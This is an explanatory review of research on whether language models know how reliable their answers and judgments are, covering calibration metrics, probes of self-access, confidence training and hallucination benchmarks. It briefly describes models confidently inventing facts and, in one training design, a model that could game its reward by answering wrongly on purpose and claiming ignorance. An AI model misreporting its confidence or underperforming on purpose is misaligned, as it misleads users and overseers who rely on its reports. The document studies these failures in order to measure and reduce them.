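# Do AI Models Know How Reliable Their Judgments Are? Self-Knowledge on Matters of Judgment and Matters of Fact

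## What the question is and how self-knowledge is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. People can ask a model about itself, such as how sure it is of an answer, what it would do in a given situation, or why it answered as it did. Its reply is called a self-report. Researchers now study how far to believe these reports, and they borrow heavily from psychology to do so. One term they have borrowed is metacognition, which psychologists use for a person's monitoring of their own thinking.

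A user asks a model for the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas and gets the answer 1494, with a stated confidence of 90%. The user then pastes in a letter from a colleague and asks how to take it. The model answers that the letter is sarcastic, again with 90% confidence. Anyone can check the date in a reference book and, over a few hundred such questions, count whether nine in ten of the answers given at 90% confidence are right. For the letter, there may be no established answer to check against, and so no way to count how often such judgments are right.

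There are three views on whether the second 90% deserves less trust than the first. One is that it does, because models have better information about their own recall of facts than about anything else they do. Another is that the apparent gap comes from the tests, in which the judgment questions tend to be harder or in a different format. A more sceptical view is that the model bases both figures on how the question looks, much as an outsider would, and not on information about itself.

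### Checkable claims and recalled answers

The treaty and the letter differ in two respects that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the claim is checkable, meaning that a record, a calculation or an observation can settle it without appeal to anyone's opinion. The second is whether the model recalled its answer from training or worked it out on the spot. The treaty's date is checkable and usually recalled, while the letter's tone is neither. A long multiplication is also checkable, but a model normally has to work it out.

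Together, these distinctions sort the tasks in the literature into four kinds. The simplest is recalling facts. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) gives an example from the quiz collection TriviaQA: in which English county was Henry I born? The answer is Yorkshire. A model can't work this out from the wording of the question, so it has either learned the answer in training or has to guess.

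Calculations and proofs are just as checkable, but the answer is worked out in steps. A program can verify a proof line by line. In a typical problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions that Steyvers and colleagues also use, a piñata costs $13 and is filled with four bags of sweets at $9 each, three at $5 and five at $7. A model that has never seen the problem can still work out the total, $99.

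A third kind of question calls for judgment but has a recorded answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) took three handwritten replies to an extra-credit exam question, "What is happiness? Are you happy?", from students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked models to match each reply to its writer. No table or formula gives the match, so a reader has to weigh the formality of one reply against the jokes in another. Lee knows the students' ages, so each match can be marked right or wrong.

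For other judgments, the only standard is what people think, such as who is to blame in a quarrel or which of two essays is better. Researchers can still score a model's answers to these against an answer key, but a key does not make the claims checkable. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses one key based on fact and another based on human judgment, though both are recorded as lists of right answers. In one task, a model must tell whether a sentence comes from a spoken or a written source, which is a matter of record. In another, it must tell whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the key is a label that a human reader chose.

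The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. If the colleague later explains that she meant every word of the letter, it moves from the fourth kind to the third. Legal questions can also be hard to classify. One item in Steyvers and colleagues' study asks whether a particular case supports a statement about insurance exclusions. The keyed answer is yes, but lawyers argue over such questions. Recall is not clearly defined either. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, count the HotpotQA dataset as a test of recall because they withheld the documents from which a model was supposed to reason. Other researchers often treat it as a test of reasoning. A model can also recall a judgment. If it calls Hamlet indecisive, it may be weighing the play or repeating what thousands of essays have said.

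Most studies vary either whether answers can be checked or how the model reaches them, but not both. Ashuach and colleagues compare trivia with mathematics, which both have checkable answers, so checkability can't explain any difference they find. Comparing trivia with essay grading changes both factors, and probably difficulty too, so any difference is much harder to interpret.

### Three kinds of self-report

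The self-report that researchers have studied most is a model's confidence in its answer. A second is a prediction of the model's own behaviour, such as which option it would pick or whether it would refuse. The third is a statement of reasons, in which the model names the considerations that influenced it and may say how much each one counted.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe an experiment on each of the last two. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and compared the predictions with those of a different model that had the same information. To study reasons, Plunkett and colleagues trained models on a classification problem in which each feature of a case had a randomly generated weight, then asked the models to report the weights. Because the experimenters had set the weights, they knew what an accurate report would be,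 which nobody knows when a model explains an ordinary opinion.

The standard of correctness differs across the three. To score a model's confidence, researchers need to know whether the answer it accompanies was right, but they score a prediction or a reason against the model's own behavior. Perhaps nobody can settle whether the letter is sarcastic, but anyone can observe whether the model calls it sarcastic on nine of ten fresh attempts. Researchers can therefore sometimes check a model's report about a judgment even when they can't check the judgment itself, which gives them a way to study the fourth kind of task that confidence alone does not offer.

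### Where a confidence figure comes from

"The model is 90% sure" can mean several things, depending on where the 90% came from.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Measuring it requires only a text interface, so it works with every commercial system, and it is what ordinary users see. It also reflects habits of written language, such as using round numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models about life expectancy and found that 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

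Researchers can also measure confidence from token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. These numbers show no rounding habit, but they measure how likely a piece of text is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem when their models reasoned in writing before answering. Once the reasoning contains "therefore the answer should be: C", the token C is close to certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a different problem, in which probability mass is split among several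 correct answers, so each one gets a low figure. For example, a model asked for one word on the tone of the letter may divide the probability among "sarcastic", "ironic" and "mocking" even though its reading of the letter is not in doubt.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, which are the numbers each layer of the model produces as it processes a question. Ashuach and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be right. A successful probe shows that information about correctness was present in the activations, but it is not a self-report, and the model may have no way of getting that information into what it writes. Steyvers and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, conclude that stated confidence is a less accurate guide to correctness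 than what researchers can recover by less direct means.

Two other methods are very common. P(True) is a hybrid in which the model classifies its own answer as true or false and the researcher records the token probability of "true". In self-consistency, the researcher asks the model the same question repeatedly and counts how often it gives the same answer.

Studies disagree about which of these signals works best. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three of them on the same 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash, one of their two models, got 91% right, but its P(True) figures averaged only 78%. Rewording the request for confidence, with the answer held fixed, moved the confidence figure across a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers. Self-consistency did worst, because the models repeated the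 same errors. On four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra attempts gave the same wrong answer. In contrast, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that self-consistency was the only one of four methods that tracked accuracy well. Their tests were mostly scientific and mathematical questions with long written answers. The studies differ in sample size (Meyer and colleagues had only eight or nine errors per model and three repetitions per question) as well as in kind of task. The kind of task may explain the disagreement, though this is a guess. A wrongly recalled fact is likely to be the same each time, while errors in a long derivation may vary between attempts. If so, the best signal for a recalled answer may not be the best one for an answer the model worked out.

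None of these signals is enough to show that a model is introspecting. Introspection here means reporting on one's own internal states on the basis of those states, rather than by inference from what any observer could see, though researchers dispute how strict the definition should be. It would give a model privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer, as anyone else in the room could. A model could likewise give sensible confidence figures just by learning that questions about medieval birthplaces are hard.

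### Calibration and sensitivity

Two properties of a confidence figure matter, and each can be present without the other. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right: of the answers a model gives at 80%, 80% should be correct. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones, whatever its average level. (Some authors write "discrimination" for the same thing.)

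Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The crudest measure of calibration is mean confidence minus accuracy. Michael and colleagues found a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% over all their questions, which is nine points of overconfidence. Errors can cancel out in this average, so a model that is far too confident on half the questions and far too hesitant on the rest may score zero.

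Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents the cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of them, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy inside each bin, and averages the sizes of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, and $\bar{p}_b$ and $\bar{y}_b$ are the mean confidence and the share of right answers in that bin. The result depends on where the bins begin and end. For that reason ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, prefer the Brier score, which does without bins:

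$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that you get the best score on average by reporting the probability you actually believe. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test did worse than that.

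The usual measure of sensitivity is AUC, the area under the curve that plots true alarms against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

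Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80 right. Model B gets 60 right, assigning 99% confidence to those answers and 98% to the 40 it gets wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 98.6% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 38.6 points |
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.386 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.384 |
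| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and has no sensitivity. Its user knows that about 20 of the answers are wrong and has no idea which. Model B is overconfident by about 39 points, and anyone who took its figures at face value would come to grief, but its sensitivity is perfect. A user who catches on can throw away every answer marked 98% and keep 60 correct ones. Relabelling the two figures would mend Model B completely. Nothing of the kind can mend Model A, because, as Müller and colleagues argue, no later correction can put back information that the scores do not contain. They also warn that ECE looks deceptively good in exactly this situation, when confidence has collapsed onto a value near the model's average accuracy. (The table shows the trouble with bins as well. Model B's two figures share a bin; give each its own and the ECE moves from 0.386 to 0.398.)

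Real models show the same separation in milder form. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence better, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that was not used in the training. AUC improved from 0.67 to 0.73. ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18, though the change in ECE was not statistically significant.

AUC has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how good the model is at the task. If a model can barely tell spoken sentences from written ones, most of its right answers are lucky guesses, and no monitor can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. A lower AUC on judgments than on trivia might then mean only that the judgments were harder.

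Psychologists ran into this problem with human subjects and dealt with it by means of signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart in noise. Servajean and Servajean argue for carrying the method over to AI. It starts with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures skill at the task itself when there are two possible answers:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

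In the spoken-or-written task, the hit rate could be the share of written sentences that the model labels written, and the false-alarm rate would then be the share of spoken sentences that it labels written. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the $z$ values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

Meta-d′ then looks at the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, one who wastes no information when rating confidence, would need in order to produce the ratings the model actually gave. Both quantities are in the same units, so one can divide:

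$$M\text{-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If the model with a d′ of 2 gives ratings worth a meta-d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75, meaning its confidence uses about three quarters of the information the task offered. A value of 1 is optimal, but higher values are possible. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, interprets them as a sign that confidence draws on information the answer itself did not use. Model B would be an extreme case on a two-choice test. If it gave 98% confidence to every wrong answer and to no right one, it had the information it needed to switch those answers and score 100.

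The M-ratio is the fairest of these measures for comparing tasks of unequal difficulty, and a few studies now report it for language models. But it assumes that the evidence for each option follows a normal distribution, and Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent findings that it does not separate monitoring from task skill as cleanly as users had thought. The greater limitation is that its standard form requires two options per question, and people rarely ask a chatbot to judge a letter by picking one of two answers. Much of the evidence on models therefore consists of ECE or AUC scores that do not control for difficulty.

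### The dependence on answer keys

All of these measures require knowing which answers were right. Probes do too, because they are trained on examples already marked right or wrong. Most calibration studies therefore use only questions with answer keys. Müller and colleagues write that calibration metrics "require unambiguous correctness labels", so they deliberately used only multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. If people or another model had graded free-form answers, they could not have distinguished poor calibration from poor grading. Meyer and colleagues do not extend their results to subjective advice or creative writing.

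The question sets that Michael and colleagues used show how this limits coverage. They consist of true-or-false trivia, school science, logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, reading passages from the SAT, ready-made answers of which about half were deliberately false, and predictions of a person's age at death, scored against American life tables. Only the reading passages resemble the letter, and even for those the examiners had chosen one correct option beforehand.

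Answer keys can be wrong even about plain facts. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer marked wrong by their trivia key and found that several were correct. For instance, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. After they corrected the key and removed one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. A confident, correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so errors in the key make a model's self-knowledge seem worse than it is.

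Judgments of the fourth kind pose a deeper problem than errors in the answer key. The person who wrote the key may be one of several reasonable readers who disagree. In that case $y_i$ has no agreed value, and how to score confidence is a problem in its own right. Most requests for a model's judgment call for open answers, but Liu and colleagues report that nobody has yet extended measures such as the M-ratio to questions of that kind.

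## The case that models know their factual recall best

When someone asks a model for Henry I's birthplace, the model either retrieves the fact or guesses. The first of the three views assumes that retrieving and guessing look different inside the model, and that the difference is specific to that model. An outsider can tell that medieval birthplaces are hard to recall, but whether a given model learned this one depends on its training data and a good deal of luck, so the best place to find out is the model itself.

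When a model has to work out an answer, there seems to be nothing comparable to find inside it. Whether it gets the cost of the piñata right depends on steps it has not yet taken, and anyone who reads the question can see what makes those steps difficult, such as how many items there are to add up. For the tone of a letter, it is hard even to name an event inside the model that would correspond to getting it right.

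The second argument for this view concerns training. Developers can teach a model to state accurate confidence by rewarding it for a good Brier score, but only on questions that someone can mark right or wrong. A model can therefore get unlimited practice at stating its confidence on trivia, but none on questions about letters from colleagues.

These arguments divide tasks differently. The argument from recall separates remembered facts from everything else, including mathematics, while the argument from training groups mathematics with remembered facts because a program can check answers to both. Evidence for one argument gives little support to the other, and the best evidence so far concerns recall.

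The optimistic tradition goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which found that models could estimate fairly accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. Later researchers trained probes that predicted from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly, in some cases before it began its answer. Neither result establishes privileged access, which would require comparing the model with an outside predictor.

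### A model's own activations against another model's

Ashuach and colleagues made that comparison with three fairly small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which each have between 7 and 9 billion weights (the numbers set during training). All three answered questions from five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, MATH contains competition math problems, and GSM1K contains school arithmetic.

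Suppose Llama is the model under study. The researchers train one probe to predict, from Llama's activations as it reads a question, whether Llama will answer correctly. They train other probes to make the same prediction about Llama from the activations of Gemma or Qwen on the same question, or from the output of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers without answering anything. If these outside probes do as well as the first, Llama's activations contain no information about its chances of success that you couldn't get from another model. Ashuach and colleagues measure the difference in AUC between a model's own probe and the best outside probe, which they call the premium gap.

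On the full test sets, outside probes matched each model's own probe in mathematics, and did so on facts for two of the three models. Gemma's own probe did better on facts, but its activations were also the best for predicting the other models' success, so Gemma may represent questions better than they do.

Earlier studies had found much the same and concluded that models have little or no private knowledge of their own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the test was at fault. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose Gemma's activations contain a private trace of Gemma having recalled the answer to a factual question. Llama's result will usually match Gemma's because the two models tend to know the same things. A probe that reads Gemma's activations can then predict Llama's correctness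 very well without detecting anything about Llama, and any private trace in Llama's own activations won't visibly improve the score.

To correct for this, the researchers rescored the probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, Gemma's success can no longer serve as a proxy for Llama's. The researchers did not retrain the probes on the subset because Gemma's success there always means Llama's failure, so a probe could have learned to detect the first and predict the second. Depending on the pair of models, the subset contained 1,588 to 2,320 of TriviaQA's 10,000 questions, but only 142 to 216 of GSM1K's 1,000.

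This time, a model's own probe beat the outsiders in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The result held when the researchers replaced their linear probes with small neural networks. In mathematics, the outsiders still matched or beat the model's own probe.

Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage on facts at about 5%, a figure that needs some care. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a model's own probe covers:

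$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

The gains in plain AUC are 0.02 or 0.03. The table shows them for a rerun in which the researchers added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a model under study and as another outsider. Each figure is an average over layers, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

| Model under study | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
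|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

The larger model shows the same pattern on two of the three factual datasets but not on the third, Mintaka, where stronger competition also makes the smaller models' gains inconsistent.

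The signal of private knowledge is present but faint in absolute terms, even on the questions where such knowledge ought to matter most. The published gains and percentages together imply that on TriviaQA Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53 and the best outsider about 0.50, which is chance. At the best single layer, the figures are roughly 0.56 and 0.48.

The outside probe scores below chance partly because of how it was trained. It learned from the full data that when the model it reads succeeds, the other model usually does too. On the disagreement questions that rule is always wrong, so anything the probe has learned about its own model's recall pushes it towards the wrong prediction. This handicap accounts for part of the gap. The main finding still holds, because the handicap would be unlikely to arise unless activations carried some information about a particular model's own recall.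 But the gap overstates the advantage of using a model's own activations, which is close to zero on an ordinary mix of trivia.

How the gap changes across layers supports the recall explanation. It is near zero in the early layers, which mostly encode wording and grammar. It becomes reliably positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network and grows from there, roughly as you would expect if the signal builds up while the model retrieves the fact. On MATH the gap fluctuates around zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the outsiders are ahead at nearly every layer.

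Most of what the probes detect, though, is apparently familiarity with the topic rather than recall of the answer. In a separate test, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns ("This text discusses...") and trained probes on what was left. These probes kept about three quarters of the original above-chance performance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and a little over half on Mintaka. Other models of the same generation will share that familiarity.

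The study supports the first view less than its headline result suggests. It compares recall with derivation, both on checkable questions, and includes no judgments. Moving from "no private information about arithmetic" to "no private information about the tone of a letter" requires an analogy that the study doesn't test. The timing also favours facts, because the probes read the activations at the end of the question, when a factual answer is at most 32 tokens away but a mathematical one may come after as many as 2,048 tokens of working. The null result for mathematics therefore shows only that there is no private trace before the working begins. A trace might still form along the way, and Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which probes could verify the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

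A probe's success also doesn't show that the signal reaches what the model writes. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, most of them much larger than those above, for yes-or-no judgments of whether they could answer each question. One set consisted of general-knowledge questions that normally come with a Wikipedia passage, here given without it. When two models differed in confidence, the more confident one was barely more likely to be the one that answered correctly, and this tendency disappeared between models of similar accuracy. The average confidence of all the models predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Haiku's own judgments, sampled 20 times per question. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.75 and 0.73. Yes-or-no judgments are coarse and could easily miss an effect as small as the one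 the probes found. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that models' self-reports reflect the private signal about recall.

### Confidence before and after solving

If signs of whether a model can recall a fact appear early, the model should be able to judge whether it can answer a factual question correctly about as well before answering as afterwards. Working through the answer should improve that judgment mainly on reasoning questions. Two studies by the same researcher are relevant to these predictions.

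Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five open models across nine datasets of facts, logic and mathematics. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set, which keeps very easy or very hard sets from distorting the comparison. Probes that read the model before it answered had an AUC of 0.70 on facts and 0.63 on both logic and mathematics. After the model answered, the AUC was 0.76 for facts, 0.72 for logic and 0.67 for mathematics. Facts led at both points, but the gap between facts and logic narrowed from 0.07 to 0.04 after the answer. This is what the view predicts, but the study had no outside probes, so we can't tell whether the early advantage on facts is private to each model.

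Stated confidence showed a different pattern in the same study. For two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, confidence stated before answering predicted errors better on logic questions (riddles and common sense) than on factual trivia, with an average AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.61.

The second study, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026), examines these two models separately. It gave them 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematical problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. Each model first estimated its chance of answering a question correctly, under instructions not to attempt it. It then answered the question under a new prompt, and finally saw its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

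| | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

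On trivia, answering the question changed each model's calibration by less than 0.01. In mathematics, answering helped both models. Claude's confidence before answering was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but once it had a solution to inspect, its confidence became the most sensitive in the table. In logic, GPT-5.4 improved a great deal, but Claude became worse calibrated and less sensitive after writing out its reasoning. Kale suggests that a long chain of argument can produce false certainty. If so, this matters for judgments as well, since a model asked about a letter will usually reach its interpretation through a series of arguments.

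Trivia has by far the lowest calibration error, which favors the first view, but the AUC results weaken that case. GPT-5.4 separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well on trivia than on anything else, and Claude did so less well on trivia than on logic puzzles until it had solved the puzzles. As with Model A in the earlier example, a model can be well calibrated and still have little ability to identify its mistakes. The trivia may therefore simply have been easier, and results from the Delegate Game, in which a model can hand a question to a teammate instead of answering it, suggest the opposite of the first view.

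### Training models to know what they know

The argument from training has clear support, because the training works. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that learned to state its confidence through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. On five sets of factual questions, its calibration error was only 0.036. Its answers exactly matched the expected ones just 27% of the time, so its average confidence must also have been low, whereas few chatbots express low confidence on questions they cannot answer.

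Models may not need rewards to become calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models, which have learned only to predict the next token, are already well calibrated on open-ended questions. But the study measured confidence by sampling the models' answers and comparing their meanings, not by asking the models to state it.

The most careful attempt to train self-knowledge itself comes from Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer to that question. Keeping the two apart means that the model cannot just look at what it wrote and endorse it. The measure is a relative of d′:

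$$d'_{\text{type2}} = z\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})\big) - z\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})\big)$$

Here "yes" means the model claims to know the answer, and "right" and "wrong" refer to its answer in the other conversation. Unlike the M-ratio, this measure does not require a two-option format, but it does not correct for skill at the task.

Because the two answers come from separate runs, ordinary gradient-based training cannot easily reward the match between them. Park and colleagues use an evolution strategy instead. They make many copies of the model with small random changes, score every copy, and move the original towards the copies that did best. A copy earns one point for a correct answer and one for a truthful report of whether it knew. If only the report earned a point, a model could score well by answering every question wrongly on purpose and reporting that it didn't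 know.

The published rates imply that before training, one small model, Qwen2.5 3B, claimed to know the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were about 70% and 31%, and its $d'_{\text{type2}}$ had risen from 0.29 to 1.02. That is slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), both far more knowledgeable models. The improvement also carried over to a different format. When the prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know", which it had never practised, its refusals and attempts matched its actual knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

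The best evidence that models can *learn* to report on their recall comes from an experiment by Park and colleagues, which tested whether self-knowledge training only makes a model better at spotting hard questions. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model half of a set of facts about invented events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Because the events were invented, nothing outside the model's training made one easier than another. Yet $d'_{\text{type2}}$ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never practised reporting on them. The model may only have recognised questions that resembled its training material, which is less than checking whether it can retrieve the answer. But even that recognition depends on the model's own history, and an outsider without the same training would lack it.

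The same researchers expect monitoring one's reasoning to be a different skill. The strength of the argument from training depends on whether they are right. If practice on questions with an answer key made a model's confidence more accurate on all kinds of questions, it would hardly matter that nobody can grade the letter.

Some results suggest that self-knowledge does not carry over from one kind of task to another. *Confidence is Not Universal*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separates reasoning tasks from retrieval and copying tasks. Confidence training transferred within each group, but training on retrieval and copying did not generalise to reasoning, and training across the two groups made both calibration and accuracy worse. A model could handle both groups once its confidence was split into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the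 evidence is. The second of these suggests that "retrieval" here largely means finding a passage in supplied text rather than remembering a fact such as a birthplace. Kale's probe-based predictors also did much worse when moved between facts, logic and mathematics, and they transferred best from one factual dataset to another.

Other results go against this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model whose confidence was trained only on mathematics and then tested on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model answered very few correctly, but its calibration improved markedly and rivalled that of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that calibration training centred on mathematics reduced severe overconfidence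 on trivia.

These findings can be partly reconciled. A model that learns from mathematics to state lower confidence will be better calibrated wherever it used to be overconfident, including on obscure trivia. This would be a transfer of caution more than of self-knowledge. But it can't fully explain the results, because the SimpleQA test also found competitive AUC scores, which a general lowering of confidence would not change. All of this training and testing used questions with an answer key, so it is unknown whether any of it carries over to a judgment about a letter. The closest thing to a test comes from separate measurements of how well calibrated models are when they judge other models' work.

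### Why models guess all the same

An obvious objection is that chatbots make up facts, which seems hard to explain if models have inside information about their recall.

Models do make up answers. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, and found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October 2026 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort. Google's models guess far less, with rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

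But a guessing rate measures how a model acts on its confidence, not how accurate that confidence is. A model that answers every question will have a guessing rate of 100%, and one that declines every question will have a rate of zero, however well either knows the limits of its knowledge. Ordinary marking penalises a wrong answer no more than a blank, so the best policy is to answer even at 5% confidence. If a wrong answer lost as many marks as a right one gained, the best policy would be to answer only above 50%. Artificial Analysis points out that the usual marking pushes both models and the companies that train them towards attempting every question.

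Two OpenAI models show how much answering policy can differ. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. If Astra had just answered less often across the board, it would have withheld correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it must have had some way of telling them apart. The figures cannot show whether Sol had the same ability but didn't use it.

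Park and colleagues' published rates imply that GPT-5.2 claimed to know the answer to 95% of the trivia questions it got right and 77% of those it got wrong. The model claims knowledge too readily to give good warning of its errors, but its claims about whether it knows an answer are as informative as those of small models trained specifically to make that judgment.

So this answers only part of the objection, because the signal itself sometimes seems to be missing. *BAS* (2026) found leading models close to perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice medical questions but poor at expressing uncertainty when they lacked a specific fact. In Kale's October study, translating trivia into Marathi, a language of western India, hardly affected GPT-5.4's calibration. But on 201 new questions that native speakers wrote about local events, its calibration error before answering rose from about 0.2 to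 0.42, and its AUC fell to 0.52. Claude's AUC fell to 0.56. Kale acknowledges that the two sets of questions differ in more than how local they are. Still, the models had mostly never learned these facts, so if failed recall produced a clear signal that models could report, it should have been easiest to see here.

A model's confidence in a fact can be better calibrated when it is measured over several wordings of the question. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models on 7,731 facts, each phrased in five ways, with a fixed list of possible answers. Most models were overconfident on a single phrasing. Averaging confidence over the five phrasings, and counting a phrasing as zero when it produced a different answer, cut the calibration error of Gemma 3 12B from 0.19 to 0.05. Models tend to give the same answer across wordings when they have properly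 learned a fact, but often don't when they were relying on a lucky association.

The first view is weakest when a model half remembers a fact. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, also presented at ICML, found that partial or outdated memory produces much more overconfidence than complete ignorance does. Chi and colleagues (2025), whose work Ashuach and colleagues discuss, offer a possible reason. When a model answers falsely because it has retrieved the wrong association, its internal states look the same as when it has retrieved the right one. The trace may therefore record that the model retrieved something, whether or not it was true. When Kale sorted 200 wrong answers by type, those with invented facts had the highest stated confidence, averaging 84% before the model answered and 76% after.

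## The case that the gap reflects difficulty and question format

On the second of the three views, differences in difficulty and question format account for most of the apparent gap between facts and judgments. A model can look well calibrated on the dates of treaties and overconfident on the tone of letters even if it monitors itself equally well on both. The questions about letters may be harder, or researchers may have asked them differently, for example by requesting a free interpretation of each letter but offering four possible dates for each treaty.

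### One rule, two levels of overconfidence

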